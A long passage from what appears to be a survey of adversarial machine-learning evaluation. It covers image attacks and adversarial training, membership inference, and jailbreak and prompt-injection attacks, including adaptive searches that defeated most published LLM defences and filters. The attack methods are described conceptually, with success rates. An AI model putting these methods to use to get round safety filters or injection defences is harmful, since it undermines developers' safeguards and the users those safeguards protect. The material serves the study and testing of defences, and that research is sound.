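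Carlini and Wagner report that the best and worst objectives differ in quality by a factor of three. They call cross-entropy the worst, but this seems inconsistent with their table, where cross-entropy succeeded every time with changes 25 to 29% longer than those of the best objective.

The objectives that failed most often all use probabilities, which respond very unevenly to changes in the logits. If there are two classes and the target's logit is 8 behind, closing the gap by 1 raises the target's probability by only about 0.0006. When the target is 1 behind, closing the gap raises its probability by 0.23, which is 400 times as much. A search that starts from the original picture therefore needs a huge c to make progress, but later the same c leaves the size of the change with almost no influence on the search. For the objective based on the shortfall from 0.5, the average c was about a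 million. Objectives that use logits can keep a single moderate c throughout, because the target's logit rises almost steadily between the original picture and the altered one.

### Putting the attack inside training

A developer can use the same kind of objective to build a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the developer's problem as

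min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, S for the permitted changes and L for the training loss. The part after "min over θ of" is adversarial risk with a general loss, as defined earlier. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the most damaging change to a given picture. The outer minimum is the developer's problem, finding weights that keep the loss low even after that change. Adversarial training alternates between the two: it attacks a batch of training pictures using the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures.

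Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that increase the loss and moves the picture back into S whenever a step takes it outside. Training on the attacked pictures might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the worst change to a picture shifts as the weights change. Danskin's theorem implies that it does if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the worst-case loss that PGD could find still fell steadily in the experiments.

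The main test used CIFAR-10, with an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. With ordinary training, the network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. With adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of them correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack in the paper. On handwritten digits, an easier task, an adversarially trained network scored 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest one.

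Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a fast attack that takes one large step, the network learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, although they could learn the task with ordinary training.

A good inner attack also takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Researchers have therefore kept working on one-step training, but it can still fail. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the strongest fast set-up its authors knew of lost its robustness in half of its runs.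 With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.45%. A multi-step method did better but used several times as much computation.

### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after these attacks and any stronger ones that researchers have reported. As of April 2026, its entries for changes of up to 8 steps per colour value included:

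| Benchmark and model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best model | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic pictures, compared with 50,000 in the benchmark's own training set. They also trained many smaller models to estimate how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. They predict that robustness will level off near 90%. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

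In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures. Around a tenth of the pictures no longer matched their original labels, so a person who described what was in them was marked wrong. Because the benchmark uses the corrupted-instance definition, a classifier may earn the last 10 points by disagreeing with people. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the attack space should be changed so that attacks produce only pictures that still match their labels.

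Most robust models on the leaderboard lose more accuracy on unaltered pictures than the top model, which loses little. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Models built to withstand changes of up to 8 steps were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, where the limit was 4 steps, the gap was 8.5 points. Only two of the 184 models with a comparable design beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

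About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a score for the exact one. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14 points. Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from earlier publications, so the comparison doesn't hold the training data fixed. Many of the robust models were trained on millions of extra synthetic images, so adversarial training itself may lower scores by more than these gaps.

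### Deriving a membership attack from a hypothesis test

In membership inference, the simplest surrogate is the model's loss on the record being tested. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so Yeom and colleagues' attack classifies a record as a member if its loss is below a fixed threshold.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, derived a better attack by treating the guess as a hypothesis test. There are two hypotheses about a model f and a record (x, y): f came from a training set that contained the record, or from one that didn't. Training involves chance, both in the choice of the other records and in the training process, so each hypothesis corresponds to a whole distribution of possible models, Q_in and Q_out. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best possible test. Among all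 tests with a given false-positive rate, the one with the highest true-positive rate says "member" when the likelihood ratio

Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

exceeds a threshold.

Nobody can compute these probabilities for a neural network with millions of weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore replaced the whole model with a single number, its confidence p in the correct label y. They estimated how this number behaves by training shadow models, which are imitations of the target model trained on similar data. Half of the shadow models had the record in their training data and half didn't. Confidence values bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attack rescales them with

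φ = log( p / (1 − p) ),

which roughly follows a bell curve. The attacker then needs only four estimates, the mean and variance of φ for each half of the shadow models. The ratio becomes

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out),

where φ now comes from the target model and N is the height of the bell curve at that point. This is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA.

An invented example shows what the likelihood ratio adds. Record A is an ordinary photograph of a cat. The average φ is 6 for models not trained on it and 6.5 for models trained on it. Record B is a strange photograph, for which the corresponding averages are 0 and 4. All the standard deviations are 1. The target model has φ = 6 on A (99.8% confidence) and φ = 4 on B (98.2%). An attack that uses only the loss would pick A as the more likely member. The likelihood ratio is 0.88 for A, which is slight evidence against membership,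 and about 3,000 for B, because a model not trained on B would almost never be this confident on it.

Training shadow models for each new record is slow. In a faster version, the attacker trains all the shadow models in advance without the target records, then tests whether the target model's confidence on a record is unusually high for a model that wasn't trained on it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's with the same number of shadow models.

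### Why a low false-positive rate

An average can hide serious harm to a few people, as the earlier discussion of advantage explained, but it can also make an attack look alarming when it can't reliably identify any members. Carlini and colleagues found such a case when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on half of the benchmark's training pictures and used the other half as non-members. The loss attack, which treats a low loss as evidence of membership, was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, its strongest candidates for membership, it was right only 48% of the time, while among the 1% with the highest losses it was always right. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members, which is seldom what an attacker wants to do.

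This is another reason to use the measure they recommend, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. The table compares LiRA with three earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. The attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues adjusts the loss for how hard each record is, and the attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Attack | Accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
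|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The two measures rank the three earlier attacks in exactly opposite order. If half of the tested records are members, about 99% of the records that LiRA flags at this threshold are members. LiRA's lead was larger on CIFAR-100, where it identified 27.6% of members and the next best attack identified 7.4%. On a collection of Wikipedia text, the difference was small, at 1.4% against 1.1%.

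These experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker had 256 shadow models, knew how the target had been trained, and trained the shadow models on data that overlapped with the target's. Carlini and colleagues report that the attack worked just as well without the overlap. The number of shadow models is a bigger obstacle for large systems. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as state of the art, provided enough shadow models are available. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss, which a developer can measure without running any attack. That ratio is itself a surrogate, and because it is a single number for the whole model, it doesn't show which people are at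 risk.

### An agreeing first phrase

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Its success condition is much broader than "the classifier answers t", because a language model could comply with a harmful request in countless different wordings. Let p(y | θ) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to the prompt θ, and let H be the set of all answers that meet the condition. The ideal objective is the probability of getting any of them:

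Σ over y in H of p(y | θ).

H is too large for anyone to compute this sum. Many automated attacks have instead maximised the probability that the answer begins with one fixed phrase of agreement, on the theory that a model will comply once it has started by agreeing. Unlike the ideal objective, this surrogate counts harmless answers that begin with the phrase and excludes harmful answers that begin in any other way.

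In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often attacks using the standard phrase achieved the goal. They ran 800 of these attacks on four open models from 2023 and 2024 and labelled every answer by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but for different reasons. Llama-2 usually refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but tended to begin with the phrase and then give an incomplete or off-topic answer.

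Attacks that made the phrase more probable led to fewer refusals but more useless answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then made the models start their answers with the phrase, which gives the surrogate its best possible value. This eliminated refusals but did not raise the success rate much.

Zhu and colleagues next replaced the standard phrase with phrases chosen for each model, favouring those that the model was already fairly likely to use and that it usually followed with a complete answer. On Llama-3, the success rate rose from about 15% of attempts to 70%. It reached 80% when the attack could write the whole prompt instead of only adding text at the end, so the last 10 points came from a larger attack space as well as a better objective. The successful answers met the paper's definition of harm, but they note that none contained materially harmful information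 beyond what was already on the internet.

### Optimising the goal more directly

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, dropped the requirement for a particular phrase. Their objective is the average score that a judge would give to the model's answers:

E over y drawn from p(y | θ) of [ score(y) ].

If the score equals the true probability that an answer is harmful, this average is the probability of a harmful answer, which is the ideal objective. Geisler and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. (The term had a related but different meaning in the proofs about surrogate losses.) The fixed-phrase objective is not consistent in this sense. In one of their examples, an attack on Gemma 1.1 made the phrase more than 60% likely, but the model followed it with a harmless answer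 that almost mocked the request.

The experiments changed only the objective in two existing attacks. With one of them, the success rate on a standard set of harmful requests roughly doubled for Llama 2 and Llama 3. The success rate rose from 2% to 50% against a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output. Anyone who had tested the defence only with the original fixed-phrase objective would have thought it nearly unbreakable.

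The new objective is still an approximation. Each step of the search estimates the average from at most four answers, so the estimate is rough. It is also biased, because the attacker selects some of those answers instead of drawing them at random. Another language model judges the answers, and the search can exploit that judge's errors as easily as the target's weaknesses.

A popular surrogate can also skew how developers defend their models. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained newer models specifically not to comply after the standard phrase. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to concentrate on the answers that the popular objective targets. A model trained this way would do well in tests that use the phrase but could remain just as vulnerable to other attacks. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but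 a test of a current model can go wrong in the same way.

### When a search finds nothing

A successful attack proves that a classifier has a weakness, but an attack can fail merely because its objective misdirects the search. Carlini and Wagner showed that this had happened with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network to reproduce the first one's output probabilities. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every picture.

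Mądry and colleagues looked for evidence that their search wasn't missing much stronger attacks. For several pictures, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the permitted changes, and the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that there might be isolated points with higher loss that gradients don't lead to. The conjecture has held up fairly well for CIFAR-10. Their strongest attack left the network with 45.8% accuracy, and AutoAttack leaves a network trained by their method with 44.04%.

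A fixed set of attacks can still overestimate how robust a particular defence is. MeanSparse, which adds a filter to the best CIFAR-10 model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place. A stronger attack that accounted for the filter reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the model without the filter. RobustBench therefore invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, each designed for one defence, and records the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved.

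Privacy attacks need a different standard of proof because a single correct guess about membership could be luck. To show that a model leaks, an attack must succeed over many records at a rate too high to be chance. A failed attack is as hard to interpret as it is for images, because a better attack may exist. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no test beats the exact likelihood ratio, but LiRA approximates that ratio with one number and two fitted bell curves, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Carlini and colleagues warned that training methods that seemed private because they resisted earlier attacks might not resist theirs. Ruling out better attacks takes a proof, such as the differential privacy bounds described earlier.

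## Retests of published attacks and defences

When an attack on a defended model fails, either the defence left little for it to find or the attack missed what was there. Uesato and colleagues define a quantity that separates the two. Let L be the model's adversarial risk, and let L̂(f) be its error rate when a particular attack f chooses the changed inputs. Then

obscurity to f = L − L̂(f).

Every change that f makes is a permitted one, so L̂(f) can't exceed L and the obscurity can't be negative.

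Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test pictures have some permitted change that makes a classifier wrong. The developer's attack finds such a change for only 250 of them, so the developer reports a risk of 25%. The true risk is 90%, and the difference of 65 percentage points is the classifier's obscurity to that attack. In practice nobody knows that the true number is 900. But if another team's attack succeeds on 850 pictures, the true risk is at least 85%, and the obscurity to the first attack is at least 60 points.

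Uesato and colleagues reran the original tests of several image defences under common conditions, then tried stronger attacks. The first three defences below protected ImageNet classifiers against changes of up to 2 steps per colour value, and the last two protected CIFAR-10 classifiers against changes of up to 8.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy after the retest |
|---|---|---|
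| Compressing the picture | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% |
| Cleaning the picture with a denoising network | 75% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | just under 47% |

The denoising network had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. In its developers' "white-box" test, the attacker crafted pictures to fool the classifier alone, then submitted them to the classifier with the denoiser in front. Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier together as one network. Running the original test for longer might never have revealed the weakness, because the attacker was searching for pictures that fool the classifier without the denoiser.

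Adversarial training held up when retested with an attack that doesn't use gradients. If the defence had worked only by masking gradients, this attack should have done much better than a gradient-based one. It left the model with 51% accuracy, and only 0.2% of the pictures resisted the gradient-based attack but not this one.

In other retests, most image defences failed. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors of altered inputs in 2017. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they examined, although the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

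Language models can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measures how many published image defences a model can break on its own. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, but on exercise-style versions they broke 79% and 75%. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

### Twelve defences for language models

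When researchers turned to language models, they often went back to testing defences against fixed lists of known attacks. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues retested eight defences against prompt injection in early 2025, and their attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each one. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues then retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

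The 12 defences work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add protective wording to the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters meant to detect attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure where they could, and chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed:

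- **Gradient search** uses the model's internals. They tried it only on RPO, because such searches are still unreliable on text.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write better attacks from the scores of its earlier attempts.
- **Evolutionary search** keeps the most promising attempts and has a language model rewrite them, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People** competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 took part.

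The table shows results on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. Each rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker's task succeeded at least once. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
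| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who used it to test a useless defence on that model would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the defence. The search shows that the undefended model was vulnerable in at least three quarters of the scenarios.

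The other defences did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the attacks in the retest evaded it every time. The model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

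Knowing how a defence works helped attackers but wasn't always necessary. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON works and in 95% with it.

Of the filters, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their modest resistance if tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

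They also warn against ranking the defences by these results, since the benchmarks and attackers varied. The attackers had ample computing power because the aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how efficiently. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before a first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and model. The retest left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text. Attacks on these designs were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, so a fair test would need scenarios in which the plan depends on that text.

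Retests have found much higher attack success rates against Circuit Breakers, although the defence itself has not changed. Geisler and colleagues raised the rate from 2% to 50%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a retest by Schwinn and Geisler that reached 100% on both released models after three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. That attack alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which few outsiders can do. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% using ordinary text.

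### What the human attackers added

People and the evolutionary search both attempted 29 of the AgentDojo scenarios. The people succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. However, up to several hundred people could try each scenario, and it counted as a success if any one of them succeeded, whereas the search ran once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

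The results look different when measured by the share of individual submissions that succeeded. On one Gemini model, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. That reduction would be valuable to a company that can lock out an attacker after a few failures, but a company whose attackers can try indefinitely would care more that somebody got through. These rates also depend on who took part. On another Gemini model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard, more likely because the attackers differed in skill and effort than because the filter helped them.

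### Replies and later retests

*Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), as revised in February 2026, still reports an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo. It also reports that basic adaptive attacks on two simpler benchmarks succeeded 0.5% and 6.4% of the time. The 1.9% and the 96% can both be correct, because the 1.9% measures the risk from AgentDojo's fixed attacks and the 96% measures the risk from a search aimed at the defended model. Of the two, only the 96% is relevant to a claim that the model resists attackers who adapt.

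Some developers now make narrower claims for their defences. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only to attacks chosen independently of the defended model. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence every attempt scored zero, which gave the search no signal to guide it. They conclude that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

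Retests in 2026 have also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gap is often smaller than in earlier tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The defences that looked strongest in fixed tests, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, had rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues had reached higher rates against all three, but the lower figures don't show that the defences have improved, because the models differed and each figure is only a lower limit on how often an attack could succeed. For jailbreaks, *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a guard that almost completely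 stopped a fixed attack but failed in about one episode in three when the attacker could revise its prompts. Both papers also propose new defences, which will need the same scrutiny.

### When a defence survives

A few defences have held. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker, which tried to extract secrets from a model and revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked none in 15,000 attacks.

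If those 15,000 attacks were a random sample of all the attacks the filter will face, we could be 95% confident that its true leak rate is below about 0.02%. But they all came from one automated attacker, so that bound doesn't cover attacks by someone with a new idea.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, retested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules outside the model. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of the benchmark's attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, written by hand to get past Progent, succeeded 2.6% of the time, so the lower limit on Progent's risk remains 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues say the result is consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder to defeat than filters that look for suspicious text, but doesn't establish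 it. They used one template and one weak model, and did not try stronger optimised attacks.

A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defence the more likely that attack was to succeed against a weak one. By this standard, the evidence for adversarial training is fairly good, because different kinds of search that had broken other defences all successfully altered about the same number of pictures. The evidence from the RAISED experiment is close to worthless, as its developers recognise. However many attacks fail, their failure does not prove robustness the way a certificate does.

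### Membership tests that didn't need the model

A published attack can also look stronger than it is. In the membership inference game, members and non-members come from the same distribution, so an adversary who ignores the model can only guess. Developers of large language models rarely release a random sample of text they held back from training. Researchers therefore assembled test sets after a model's release, often by taking members from before the training data's cutoff date and non-members from after it.

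Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such test sets for models of text and images. For each one, they built a simple classifier that did not use the target model but still beat the best published attack. The table gives six of the results. TPR is the true-positive rate at the stated false-positive rate. AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5.

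| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | TPR at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Recent and older books (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Captioned images (LAION-MI) | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Preprints, all earlier months against one | TPR at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
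| Preprints, one month against the next | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA takes its members from pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking whether the latest date in a passage fell before 2023 identified 52.3% of members, more than the best published attack did, and a classifier that counted words did better still.

A shorter gap reduces the problem but may not remove it. Preprints from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and "iccvfinalcopy" is a command in the paper template of a conference whose submission deadline fell in the same month. Some of the published attacks' success may have come from real traces of training in the model, but these test sets can't show how much.

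*SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found the same flaw and counted at least ten new attacks evaluated on such data. In one case, researchers had tried to prevent the flaw by matching member and non-member books by original publication year. A word-counting classifier still separated the two sets almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier's AUC was still 0.89, partly because the two sets differed in old-fashioned formatting and vocabulary.

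A random split made before training solves this problem, and the Pile, a public collection of training text, has one. On seven parts of the Pile, the word-counting classifier had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55, close to guessing. Published attacks on the model Pythia, including five recent ones that supposedly improved on earlier attacks, also did little better than guessing on a lightly filtered version of this data.

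That version also illustrates the problem of repeated text on the internet. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's non-member Wikipedia articles also appear in the training data. A model may therefore have seen much of a "non-member" during training, which makes membership both harder to detect and less clearly defined. Researchers can remove the overlapping non-members, but the remaining texts are unusual. After strict filtering, the word-counting classifier's AUC on computer code from GitHub rose from 0.51 to 0.86, so word counts could again distinguish members from non-members.

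### Stronger attacks under controlled conditions

These results refute the tests, but they don't establish that language models keep their training data private. Most of the attacks were weak ones that avoided the computation needed to train shadow models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the poor results were due to the attacks or the models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a fixed collection of web text, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA).

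With 128 shadow models, the LiRA attack clearly did better than guessing. But for models trained once on each text, with the usual amount of data for their size, its AUC was never above 0.7. The AUC didn't rise steadily with model size. It was 0.59 for the smallest model, 0.70 for one with 85 million parameters and 0.55 for the largest. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a shortage of shadow models wasn't limiting the attack, though a different attack might do better.

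LiRA's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when Hayes and colleagues repeated training data, making two passes over half the dataset instead of one pass over all of it. They also found no correlation between how easily LiRA recognised a text and how easily the text could be extracted from the model, so a low score on one test doesn't imply safety on the other. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and the irregular trend makes it risky to extrapolate.

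### Membership as cause and effect

Few auditors can train thousands of models. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) examines what they can learn without doing so, by treating membership in the training data as a cause of the attack's score. Let Y(1) be the attack's score for a text if the model trained on it, and Y(0) the score if it didn't. Memorisation is then the average of Y(1) − Y(0).

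Training a new model for each text, with a coin flip to decide whether to include it, is like a randomised medical trial. Training one model with a separate coin flip for each text is also a randomised trial, but the texts interfere with one another because each affects the shared model. Collecting members and non-members after the model's release is an observational study, in which other differences between the two groups can be mistaken for an effect of training.

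Even and colleagues correct for such differences between members and non-members by reweighting, as epidemiologists do. They first train a classifier, without using the target model, to estimate the probability π(x) that a text like x is a member. They then weight each non-member by π(x)/(1 − π(x)), so that the non-members as a group resemble the members.

Suppose 90 of 100 members are old texts and 10 are new, while 10 of 100 non-members are old and 90 are new. The attack gives every old text a score of 0.8 and every new one 0.4, regardless of membership. Members then average 0.76 and non-members 0.44, which looks like memorisation. But π is 0.9 for old texts and 0.1 for new ones, so each old non-member has a weight of 9 and each new non-member a weight of 1/9. The 10 old non-members now count as 90 and the 90 new ones as 10. The weighted average for non-members is therefore 0.76, the same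 as for members, and the apparent memorisation disappears.

Even and colleagues checked the method where they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned a small language model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The correction lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result with held-out Biden titles as non-members. With image classifiers, it lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 in a properly matched comparison. In another experiment, the uncorrected result exceeded the limit that the model's differential privacy guarantee places on any membership attack, so it couldn't have come from leakage alone.

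The correction works only if texts like each member could also have appeared among the non-members. In WikiMIA, the dates separate the two groups almost completely, so hardly any non-members could stand in for the older pages, however heavily an auditor weighted them. The classifier must also detect every difference between the groups that affects the attack's score. If it misses one, such as a subtle change in writing style, the auditor can still mistake that difference for memorisation in the corrected result.

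## Checking whether the success test measures the goal

Success rates in a retest depend on what the tester counts as a success. When the success condition is "harmful output", the rates also depend on the judge's mistakes, so researchers compare judges' verdicts with those of human readers.

### From refusal phrases to trained judges

In 2023, researchers often judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the model's answer against a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of more than two dozen phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This test is free to run and anyone can repeat it, but it detects signs of refusal rather than harm. It can therefore count a string of nonsense as a success, and it counts complete instructions for a crime as a failure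 if they mention that the crime is illegal.

The measured success rate also depends on the length of the answer. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that changing the number of tokens a model could generate changed the success rate under phrase matching by up to 30%, probably because a longer answer has more chances to contain a listed phrase. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a version of Llama 2 as a judge, using verdicts from GPT-4. On about 600 answers that people had labelled, this judge matched the human label 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for an earlier GPT-4 judge and 69.9% for phrase matching. Mazeika and colleagues had tuned GPT-4's instructions on the same answers, so the new judge's accuracy on other answers may be lower.

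They also tested the judges on three kinds of unusual answer. Phrase matching correctly classified 45% of answers that began with a refusal and then complied, 28% of harmless paragraphs, and 35% of harmful answers to a different request. The new judge correctly classified at least 93% of each kind.

Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if the computer code it wrote doesn't work. They chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its ability. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, instead ask how much an answer would help the attacker. Their judge, a language model with a scoring rubric, decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

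(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing scores 0.5. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model to reproduce the rubric's scores.

To check the judges, they collected 1,361 answers from four models under 17 kinds of jailbreak and used the median rating from five people as the correct score. In the table, bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, and error is the average size of that difference. Rank correlation compares how the judge and the people ranked the jailbreaks, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse.

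| Judge | Bias | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 judge from the PAIR attack | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

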